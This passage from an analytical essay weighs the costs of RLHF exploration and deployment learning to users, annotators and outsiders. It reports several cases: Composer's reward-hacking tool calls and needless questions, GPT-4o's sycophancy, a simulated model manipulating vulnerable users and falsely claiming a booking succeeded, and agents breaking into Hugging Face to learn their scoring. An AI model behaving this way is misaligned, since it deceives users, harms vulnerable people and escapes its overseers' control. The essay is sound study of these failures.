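A single number is enough because β controls only how often people get the apparent best option, and the best way to divide the other rounds doesn't depend on whose losses count. Evidence against each inferior option should build up at the same rate, which takes few tries for an option that is clearly bad. When β is close to 1, an option that falls short by 0.2 should get 25 times as many tries as one that falls short by 1. Top-two Thompson sampling eventually divides the rounds this way without further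 adjustment. Someone who wants to protect participants and someone who wants a quick answer can therefore use the same method and disagree only about β.

All this assumes that the benefit of giving the best option to the remaining population far exceeds the cost of finding it. Qin and Russo say that their results don't suit small populations, expensive experiments or options whose differences are almost undetectable. A popular chatbot has a large population of users, but two candidate versions of it may differ very little. The learner in this model also stops only when it is nearly certain which option is best, so treating people better during learning makes the experiment longer but doesn't make the final choice worse. A developer with a fixed annotation budget can't pay for a longer experiment, and has to accept a less certain final choice instead.

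### Tests on language models

There is less direct evidence from language models, but results from Liu and colleagues in 2024 suggest a conflict. They compared three rules, and the one for live users gave the best responses during learning but the weakest final model.

Part of that conflict may come from the training method. Liu and colleagues give two reasons why the rule for live users learned more slowly. Comparing two similarly good responses provides less information, and it also produces smaller updates because the training method learns from the contrast between the winner and the loser. A different method might reduce the second disadvantage without showing anyone a worse response.

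Liu and colleagues also used small models, versions of the open Pythia family with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters that were trained to summarize posts. When they replaced the simulated judge with GPT-4o-mini in a separate test, their own method still performed best, but two rival methods swapped ranks. The order of the three rules under one simulated judge may therefore not hold when people are the judges.

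In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 varied training prompts. A much larger model, trained on real human choices, simulated the judgments. Their method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match conventional training on 200,000.

The method differs from conventional training in two relevant ways. It updates the model after every 64 comparisons, so later pairs come from a better model, which should benefit both the people who read them and the final result. It also chooses pairs for the information they provide, and only this change is likely to make the displayed responses worse. Asghari and colleagues score the updated model by how often the simulated judge prefers its responses to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts, so the score doesn't include the quality of the responses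 displayed during training.

Faster learning can reduce the total loss even if it treats people worse during the learning period. In an invented example with 200,000 people, one method causes a loss of 0.30 for each of the first 20,000 people, or 6,000 in all, and 0.01 for each of the remaining 180,000, which brings the total to 7,800. A gentler method causes a loss of 0.10 for every person, for a total of 20,000. The faster method leaves most people better off but the first 20,000 worse off.

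Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods, which update the model continually, improved it for a while and then made it much worse. They prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal. If this decline happened during deployment, users would receive the bad responses until the developer noticed.

Other recent work also tends to measure either the quality of the final choice or treatment during learning, but not both. *AERO* (2026) compares a new method with that of Liu and colleagues by win rate at equal numbers of labels. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures regret summed over all rounds. A win rate for one method and a total regret for another can't show how much a developer must give up on one measure to improve the other.

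### Whether deliberate exploration is needed

The conflict would be milder if a model could learn enough without anyone choosing responses for the information they provide. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen when training includes a penalty for departing from a reference model. The learner simply trains on its current estimates, and its regret still grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

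The penalty makes this possible by keeping the model's responses varied. For scores between 0 and 1 and a penalty of weight β, the factor described earlier, e^(1/β), also limits how much less likely a response can become. Responses that the reference model gives fairly often therefore keep appearing, and the learner keeps getting evidence about them.

But the same factor appears in the bound on regret, and it grows from about 7.4 when β is 0.5 to about 22,000 when β is 0.1. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) argues, by contrast, that a model may never try the best response if it gives that response a small probability. It cites a result that, without deliberate exploration, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with 1/β. The two papers are compatible, since deliberate exploration may add little when the penalty is strong, but the learner may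 need it when the penalty is weak.

Even with a strong penalty, the logarithmic regret doesn't measure what users would experience. In each round, the learner takes one response from the current model and the other from the unchanged reference model. Wu, Yang and colleagues count only the current model's shortfall, so the regret may leave out a loss in every round for a user who reads both responses. They also measure regret against the best model under the penalty. If the reference model hardly ever gives the best response, the penalty may keep that response rare, and the regret doesn't count this as a loss.

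### An experiment that would measure the conflict

To find out how large the conflict is for current models, researchers would have to measure both losses in one experiment with real people. They could give four copies of one model the same prompts and assign people to the copies at random. One copy would show the two responses that look best, another would use Thompson sampling, a third would pair a promising response with an uncertain one, and a fourth would show the most uncertain pair. Everything else, including the training method, would stay the same.

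Raters whose judgments the models never learn from would score a sample of the responses shown during learning. If one copy's responses average 0.70 and another's 0.76 on the same prompts, the first has 0.06 more regret per round. This difference doesn't depend on the value of the best possible response, which nobody knows. The raters would also compare the final models on new prompts, including unusual ones. Researchers would need to repeat both evaluations after, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons, since the best method can change with the number of rounds.

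Small differences between the final models would be the hardest to measure. In the earlier break-even example, the final losses differed by 0.009 per use. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the better model only about 50.2% of the time, and researchers would need roughly 390,000 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that preference. With 20,000 comparisons, they could detect a preference of 51%, which corresponds to a difference of 0.04 per use. If they found no difference, a developer with a few thousand later uses could choose the gentler method at little risk. But over a million uses, an undetected difference of 0.03 per use would add up to a loss of 30,000.

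## What learning during deployment costs users and developers

Several companies already train models on the reactions of live users. A user can get a worse response because the system is exploring, or because it learned something wrong from earlier users. In the cases developers have described, wrong lessons caused most of the harm.

### Cursor's coding model

Cursor makes a code editor that includes Composer, a model that writes and changes programs on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains Composer on users' reactions.

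The editor records what users do after each response, and Cursor converts these records into rewards. Each round of training uses billions of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) from work with the current version. Cursor then runs the adjusted model through tests, including the CursorBench benchmark, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so a user may work with several versions of Composer in one day.

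Cursor has a reason to update its model quickly. Users' reactions to an old version are partly about mistakes that the current one no longer makes, and training on them raises the risk of reinforcing a habit beyond the point where it helps. But a mistake in a user's program may take weeks to surface, much longer than the five-hour update cycle, and by then Cursor could have released dozens of newer versions.

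In an A/B test, Cursor measured these changes after training Composer 1.5 in this way:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the model that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, and don't say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If 80% of edits stayed in the code before and the change is relative, the new figure would be 81.8%, and Cursor would need about 7,300 edits from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A popular editor collects that many quickly, so the improvement may well be real. But some of the drop in complaints could come from the shorter wait, and an edit that stays in the code may still contain an unnoticed bug.

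The figures also don't measure what users lost while the model was learning. Cursor hasn't published how many versions it rejected, how many people worked with a faulty one, or for how long. An A/B test only compares two versions with each other, so it can't measure the regret of either.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer works by calling tools, such as those that read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the model had made an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls when a task looked likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. The user got a failed attempt that left no trace in the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

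The other fault was harder to recognize. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and the model received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave the model no reason to stop asking them. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that the model was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

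Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose such faults better than simulations do. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but a programmer who needs working code will object, so each attempt at cheating becomes something like a bug report. This is plausible for code, because users can run it. But Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring, not complaints, with catching the needless questions, and they don't explain how they found the broken calls. They also assume that the reward reflects what users want, but it didn't in either example.

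Developers can also find cheating in simulations, before any user is affected. Cursor trained a later model, Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and reported that these tasks also led to unexpected cheating. Real users may reveal faults that a simulation would miss, but they lose time in the process.

### Suggestions that people can ignore

Cursor first used this method on Tab, its code-completion model, which suggests the next piece of code while a programmer types. Jackson and colleagues call it highly effective there but give no figures. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for a similar system at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. That system records the code before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer has moved on, and treats the code that is now between the two as the right answer. A language model then trims this answer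 to a length that a person could check in seconds. After the code-completion model was trained on such data, programmers accepted 35.7% of its suggestions, up from 25.7%, and performance kept improving as the data grew.

Programmers still rejected almost two-thirds of the suggestions. But ignoring a bad suggestion takes perhaps a second, and the programmer provides the correct answer by continuing to type. Few other kinds of deployment let a model learn from its mistakes with so little inconvenience to users.

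Schnabel, Bennett, Dumais and Joachims tested how many bad film recommendations people will tolerate, in a study described in Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*. They asked more than 600 people to choose a film on an invented streaming service that showed five recommendations at a time. Some of the recommendations were random films, which represented the worst case of exploration. Their number varied by group, from none to all five.

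When one or two of the recommended films were random, people didn't rate the recommendations as significantly less relevant, helpful or transparent. When more were random, ratings fell and people interacted with the recommendations much less. Heavy exploration therefore also left the system with fewer reactions to learn from.

The result doesn't show that light exploration is harmless to users. If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 100 people. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 0.4 standard deviations. The participants could also choose from other films, whereas a user who gets a single experimental response from a chatbot under Thompson sampling has no other response to choose. Showing two responses is closer to the film experiment, provided the user can tell which is better.

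### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model also fueled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for correctness, safety, whether users like a response, and other qualities. For this update it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer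 agreeable responses.

Standard evaluations before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. OpenAI trusted the positive signals from users, which it later admitted was "the wrong call". The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied on users' approval, as did part of the training.

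OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the update reached most of them and led one in 100,000 to a harmful decision, it would have harmed up to 5,000 people within a few days.

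The model gave these people the responses that its training had identified as best, so the bad responses they received weren't a result of OpenAI exploring. Regret per response, if calculated from thumbs-up ratings, would probably have fallen while the advice got worse.

OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published how much each contributed, so the episode doesn't prove that ratings caused the flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, provide more direct evidence about what people reward. They used a language model to grade about 42,000 examples from three collections of human choices, and distinguished claims that deserved agreement from those that didn't. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

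| Who made the choices | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Overall, crowdworkers favored agreement slightly more than users did. The large difference appears when someone is wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those conversations, users strongly favored agreement, while annotators in the third collection slightly favored correction. Differences in the collections' conversations and instructions could explain part of this, but a developer who replaces annotators with users would still have reason to check conversations about moral and personal mistakes separately.

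### Approval-seeking and vulnerable users

A model can also learn to treat a few people badly while treating everyone else well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed this in simulations before the GPT-4o update. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on approval from simulated users. In one scenario, the users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as wanting to take drugs again, and some approved when the chatbot encouraged those urges.

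Even when only 2% of users gave such approval, the model learned to recognize those users from information about their character. It encouraged their harmful plans but gave everyone else appropriate advice. In another scenario, the model failed to book a trip and the user couldn't see the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

The average approval rate would hide the harm to the vulnerable 2% of users. Suppose users approve of 60% of responses, and manipulation raises approval among the 2% to 90%. The average rises to 60.6%, so a developer who looks only at approval would see a small improvement. Williams and colleagues also ran standard sycophancy and toxicity tests on the model that had learned to target the 2%, and its scores were no different from before training.

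The researchers' remedies only partly worked. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved scores on the safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking scenario, though, the model being trained stopped lying about the booking and began to talk users out of making one.

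Williams and colleagues also explain that annotators are harder to exploit than users because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge a response, while a user's messages provide much more. With annotators, the model can only learn tricks that work on them in general. This is a reason for learning before deployment, regardless of who can best bear a bad response.

The experiment was limited because the model was small, language models played the users, and Williams and colleagues chose scenarios in which they expected trouble. The GPT-4o update later showed that real ratings can contribute to flattery, but OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that current models adapt to the person. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement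 by 7 percentage points on average. That effect came from information in the prompt, not from training on approval. But a developer who trains a model on approval and also gives it user profiles rewards the model for pleasing each user and supplies the information it needs to do so.

### When a small model learns and when it decays

Learning from users' replies also depends on reading them correctly. Kongsilp (2026) studied this over weeks of nightly training in *Learning through Discernment*. A model with 0.6 billion parameters worked as a shopping assistant in a simulated shop. It attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as good. The study covered 127 runs, the longest lasting a simulated year.

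When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score on separate test tasks rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score averaged 55 after a week but only 27 after two. In five runs that lasted a year, the model judged its own work and also saw the user's comments. Its score in those runs ended at an average of 5, lower than before training.

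Kongsilp then had a separate model interpret the users' reactions. With simulated users who reacted politely to failure, as many people do, three of five runs collapsed after the first night, and the shopping model in those runs soon stopped buying anything. In one case, the shopping model had bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The separate model counted this as full approval, so the shopping model was trained on the failed attempt.

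A more careful version of the reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. With this version, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. But clear approval was rare, so the model got only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when the judge had access to the outcome. By day 60, those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of their lessons were wrong. Kongsilp did not establish why the scores fell.

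Reading users' reactions correctly didn't help when users couldn't see whether the model had succeeded. In a simulated customer-service task, customers didn't know whether the model had changed their booking, and they sincerely thanked it after failures. Of the conversations that the system reading their reactions accepted as lessons, 80% were failures. In a month, the share of test tasks completed by a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 23% to 4%. The share also fell, to 13%, in runs that trained the model only on true successes, so misleading thanks can't explain the whole decline.

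Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces little except failures. The first night gives better evidence, since all the runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that relied on a separate reader, the model learned from a failed attempt that night in seven, and six of those seven ended with a score of 3 or less.

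All the users were simulated, and the models were far smaller than a commercial chatbot. A single misread thank-you can dominate a night's training when there are only a few lessons, but it hardly matters among the billions of tokens Cursor uses. More data doesn't correct an error that many users share, though, such as thanking a chatbot for wrong tax advice they can't check.

### What developers gain and risk

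Developers pay annotators for every judgment, but collecting feedback from users costs them almost nothing. User feedback is also realistic. Jackson and colleagues point out that simulating the person who directs the work is much harder than simulating a computer. The improvement at Tencent came from corrections that programmers were making anyway.

The developer's checking costs reduce the savings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested each new version for seven days, typically on 10% of users, with another 10% as a comparison group. Seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch increased both the number of people who engaged and how much they engaged.

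The other version had learned to get high scores from a reward model rather than to please people. The reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from Meta's own testers. Engagement among people who used the characters fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. It also relies mainly on trained annotators for its rewards, because signals from users are noisy even after filtering. It selected training examples using only two of those signals, whether a person continued the conversation and whether they gave a thumbs-up.

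A limit of 10% for a week means a bad version can affect fewer people. But Meta's test measured engagement, and flattery can increase engagement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. It also reports that people trust sycophantic models more, and argues that developers therefore have little incentive to make them less sycophantic.

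Users can also lose trust in a chatbot once they notice the flattery. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, some users who felt manipulated stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. A developer may therefore see engagement rise for months before it loses those users.

Withdrawing a bad version is harder when versions follow each other quickly. OpenAI took about two days after the full release to recognize the problem with GPT-4o. At Cursor's fastest pace, a company would have released nine more versions in that time, each trained on users' reactions to a faulty one. Restoring an old model also doesn't undo what people did on the advice of the new one.

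### Lawsuits over chatbots

In 2026, Kentucky became the first American state to sue a chatbot company, Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) lists claims of product liability, negligence, and deceptive and unfair trade practices.

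In two allegations about learning from users, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) objects that ChatGPT learns from people's conversations by default, however sensitive they are, and calls sycophancy a "design feature". According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Florida also quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement about GPT-4o's flattery.

On June 12, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. Harvey (2026) reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* that the states want records on sycophancy and how the company keeps users engaged. Eight more states sued on October 14. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable so people would trust it and spend more time with it, according to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

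Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that OpenAI responded by saying it has already built protections for children into ChatGPT and wants rules that cover the whole industry. The states still have to prove their allegations. Levy also mentions an $18 billion settlement that Meta reached in August over children's safety, which concerned social media rather than chatbots but shows how large such liabilities can become.

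### Which harms come from learning

Much of what the states describe could happen with a model that never learned from users. Florida's examples include lawyers who cited invented court cases in filings and a teenager who died after ChatGPT allegedly told him that two drugs were safe to combine. Attributing a harm to learning requires comparing the model with the same model without that learning.

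| Harm | Would a model without the new learning have caused it? |
|---|---|
| Flattery after the GPT-4o update | Less of it, since the previous version was more balanced |
| Composer's deliberately broken tool calls | Probably not, since they were a way to avoid a training penalty |
| Invented court cases | Yes |
| Dangerous advice about drugs | Possibly, though training on approval could make it more likely |

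Learning during deployment can also do less harm than freezing the model. A model that learned from lawyers' corrections might invent fewer court cases, and a developer that froze it would leave later users with the old errors. The net harm of learning is the harm it adds minus the harm it prevents, and the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit.

Developers could often make this comparison by giving the same conversation to the versions before and after an update, but users don't have the old version. A state that sues over a deceptive or unsafe product may not need to show which training signal made the model agreeable, so a developer could be liable whether or not learning caused the harm. The developer would still need the comparison to know what to fix. But publishing the result carries a legal risk. Florida used OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update as evidence against the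 company.

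## What learning before deployment costs annotators, outsiders and developers

A developer can avoid experimenting on its users by finishing the model's learning before release. Liu and colleagues call poor responses "safe to try" at that stage, but a violent or hateful response can still distress the annotator who reads it, and an agent can harm people who never see its responses.

### Data workers in Kenya

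Ephantus Kanyugi, who has labeled images in Kenya since 2018, told the news agency AFP (2025) about spending whole days looking at dead bodies and crime scenes. Labelers had to zoom in on wounds and outline them so that a model could learn from the images. "Mental health support was not provided," Kanyugi said. He is vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, a group of about 800 workers in Nairobi. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports on the association's campaign for the underpaid Kenyans who train AI, moderate content and do the work behind sex chatbots.

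Wilson, Mair and colleagues surveyed 134 Kenyan data workers in December 2025 for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). Eighty-nine said they saw graphic content at work, 60 of them every day. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540, and about half the workers worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Someone who earns $250 a month for 50 hours a week makes about $1.15 an hour.

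People who saw graphic content more often didn't earn more, even compared with others who had similar hours and experience. This weakens the argument from paid consent, which is more convincing if people can ask for more money when the work is worse. Refusing the work may not be realistic either. Wilson and colleagues cite an unemployment rate of 67% among Kenyans aged 15 to 34.

The survey reached people through a workers' collective, so workers with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Half of the respondents moderated content, and only 33 of the 134 checked user preferences, the task closest to comparing a model's responses. Wilson and colleagues asked about exposure and pay but did not measure distress.

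### Distress among moderators and labelers

The best measurements of distress come from content moderators, who decide whether to remove posts, images and videos from online platforms. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave questionnaires to 166 moderators, recruited mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Clinical interviewers also assessed 19 moderators in the Seattle area and, for comparison, 26 people there who labeled data or provided technical support and didn't expect to see disturbing content. In the table, PTSD stands for post-traumatic stress disorder.

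| | Moderators abroad | US moderators | US labelers and support staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | – | 5.3% | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | – | 15.8% | 0% |
| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

Five of the 19 US moderators had probable PTSD based on a questionnaire, but interviewers diagnosed it in only one. The interviewers asked specifically about trauma from the work, whereas the questionnaire covers trauma from any part of a person's life. The questionnaire's rate of 26% therefore probably overstates how many moderators have PTSD because of their jobs. The interviewers still found more symptoms among moderators than in the comparison group, and three moderators had a current mood disorder, compared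 with nobody in the other group.

Nobody assessed these workers before they started, so some of the difference may have existed already. The comparison group also had problems, including more hazardous drinking, and Gauthier and colleagues note that customer support can be distressing work.

Pay doesn't obviously explain the results. Most US moderators earned at least $90,000 a year and most of those abroad earned $30,000 or less, yet the two groups had similar questionnaire rates. However, the US group had only 19 people, so the true rate of probable PTSD among such moderators could be anywhere from about 9% to 51%.

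Moderators who spent more hours a day on distressing content didn't have significantly worse symptoms. Most of them spent about four hours or less, so the study could show little about the effects of eight hours. Moderators with a lower opinion of their workplace culture tended to be more depressed, both in Seattle and abroad. Depression may also make people judge their workplace more harshly, and in the US study opinions of the workplace didn't predict who would be depressed three months later.

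### Red-teaming with good support

Studying people who did disturbing work under good conditions can separate the effect of the content from that of bad working conditions. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied red-teaming, in which people try to make a model produce harmful responses so that its developer can fix them. The 20 testers were students and graduates of South Korean regional universities, whom many Koreans look down on. For 45 minutes, they tried to get chatbots to produce insulting stereotypes about people like themselves.

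The researchers turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. They warned the others about the content and paid them $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours. Testers could stop at any time and keep the full payment. Researchers trained in counseling watched for distress, and afterwards the testers could follow a guided breathing exercise and contact free counseling services.

Their distress still rose sharply, by about 1.1 standard deviations of the individual changes. They also came to believe that other people thought less of their group, but their self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame, or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. None of the 20 reported lasting distress.

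Yet 14 of the 20 testers said that 45 minutes was too short, and many valued the chance to protect others from the same treatment, which suggests that workers can find a task both upsetting and worth doing. Part of the distress may have come from the difficulty of the task. Testers who found it more frustrating had a larger rise in negative feelings, and the study had no comparison group that did equally demanding work with harmless content.

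Red-teaming can also be harder on people than reading, because testers have to play someone with bad intentions. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) therefore looks for safeguards in professions with similar demands, including acting and conflict photography.

### Secrecy, unpaid hours and lawsuits

Other harms come from how companies organize the work. In Jacobin's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation* (2025), a Colombian moderator describes having nightmares but being afraid to discuss the content in therapy because of a secrecy agreement. In Gauthier and colleagues' international group, moderators who had told fewer people about their work had worse symptoms of depression and, among those who had experienced trauma, worse symptoms of PTSD. This doesn't prove that secrecy made them ill, since people who feel worse may also talk less. But a company could let workers discuss the content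 with a therapist without losing any training data.

Pay can also be lower than it appears. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports what workers for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, said they earned per hour after counting unpaid meetings, administration and training. One in Portugal estimated about $4, one in the United States less than $5, and one in Germany $7. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unpaid training and a lack of mental health protections among the problems of American data workers. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) reports accusations that Scale AI spied on the people who train its clients' models.

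Morgante (2025), in *AI Trainers Exposed to 'Deeply Unsettling' Content File Suit*, describes a class action that contract workers filed against Scale AI and two related firms on January 17, 2025. The workers allege that the firms failed to tell them how disturbing the content would be, and that the content caused them severe psychological harm. According to All Global News' *Scale AI Faces Third Worker Lawsuit in a Month*, the six plaintiffs say they had to write prompts about violence and child abuse without adequate support. Scale answered that it warns workers in advance, lets them opt out and offers wellness programs.

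Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle a separate case over wages, and a California court gave preliminary approval, according to the law firm King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale in California between December 2020 and February 2026. It doesn't establish that the content harmed anyone. Unpaid wages are easier to prove because lawyers can calculate them from hours worked, whereas a worker with depression has to show that the job caused it.

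Annotators would still work unpaid hours if a developer stopped showing them disturbing responses, and good pay would not prevent all the distress that Kim and colleagues observed. Most annotators probably compare harmless text, and for them pay and conditions matter more than content.

### Fewer labels, but possibly worse ones

Selecting responses efficiently means people have fewer to read, but it can change what kind they read. *Is More Data Better?* (Kirk, Vidgen and Hale, 2022) simulated a program that learns to detect abusive comments. The study used 20,000 comments that people had already labeled, 5% of them abusive, and hid each label until the program requested it. The program started with 20 labeled comments, then repeatedly requested labels for the 50 it was least sure about.

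On Wikipedia comments, a program that chose the comments it was uncertain about for labeling needed 220 labels to reach 90% of the score of a program trained on all 20,000. Choosing comments at random took 100 to 150 more labels. But as the first program continued, the share of abuse among the comments it chose rose from 5% toward half. The table shows estimates of how much abuse people would read with each method.

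| Method | Labels | Abusive comments read |
|---|---|---|
| Label everything | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Label at random, to 90% of the full score | 320–370 | 16–19 |
| Label the most uncertain, to 90% of the full score | 220 | Up to about 110 |

The last figure assumes that half of the selected comments are abusive. Even if only a quarter were, annotators would read 55 abusive comments, about three times as many as with random selection. Choosing by uncertainty exposes annotators to less abuse than labeling everything, but probably to more than random selection to the same standard.

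The benefit may also disappear if the developer wants the best possible program. A program trained on 2,000 selected labels scored higher than one trained on all 20,000. If half of those 2,000 comments were abusive, annotators would have read every abusive comment in the collection and skipped only harmless ones.

These are inferences from a simulation, and nobody measured how annotators felt. Kirk and colleagues measure harm by the number of items labeled, but acknowledge that uncertain items may be slower, harder or more harmful to label. Harmless items may also give people a break from the abuse. Gauthier and colleagues suggest studying how the amount, timing and grouping of disturbing content affect moderators, which would help settle whether 50 abusive comments in a row are worse than 50 spread over a week.

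The same could happen when a developer uses uncertainty to choose which of a model's responses annotators read, depending on the subject. An uncertain response to a request for a recipe is probably just a strange recipe. But when a prompt asks about suicide, the reward models may disagree most about responses on the border between help and harm, which an annotator then has to read closely.

### Which costs technical papers count

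Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, look for the best of several language models by comparing their responses in pairs. Each model has a known price per response, and a comparison costs the sum of the two prices. Their method finds the best model with a chosen chance of error, and when that chance is small, the total price is close to the lowest possible. The total doesn't include the time of the people who judge the responses.

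The method rules out a model by pairing it with the opponent that provides the most evidence for each cent spent. Suppose model A beats model C 60% of the time and model B beats C 70% of the time. Responses from A and C cost 1 cent each, and one from B costs 20 cents. For a 5% chance of error, the formula gives a minimum of about 80 comparisons with A to rule out C, or about 20 with B.

| Opponent for C | Comparisons | Cost of responses | Cost including 10 cents' pay per comparison |
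|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | $1.60 | $9.60 |
| B | 20 | $4.20 | $6.20 |

If only the price of responses counts, the method chooses A and collects 60 more judgments from annotators. If the annotators' pay counts too, it chooses B. Gharat and colleagues could include this pay without changing their mathematics, by adding half of it to the price of each model. They could also add an amount for distress, if someone could estimate it for each model in advance.

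Papers on active learning more often count labels. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* limits the number of human judgments and, in its theory, scores the final model on the prompt where it does worst. This protects later users with unusual requests better than scoring it on its average performance would. But the limit counts every label the same, whether an annotator compared two haikus or two descriptions of an assault.

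The number of labels is a reasonable measure of what a developer pays when all labels have the same price. It becomes misleading when papers present a saving in labels as a saving for annotators. Annotators paid by the task may even lose income if the developer needs fewer labels, unless the price per label rises.

### Harm to outsiders

Annotators at least know they are taking part, but nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the platform in July 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

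A company that suffers a break-in has to find out what the intruders reached and secure its systems again, and its customers may have to check their own. Regret doesn't include any of this work, and the recorded regret may even fall if the break-in helps an agent score higher.

Limiting the number of training rounds limits how much an annotator reads, since comparing 100 pairs means reading 200 responses. It doesn't limit this kind of harm in the same way, because a single action by an agent can affect thousands of people. Developers also need evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release, so they can't simply skip them.

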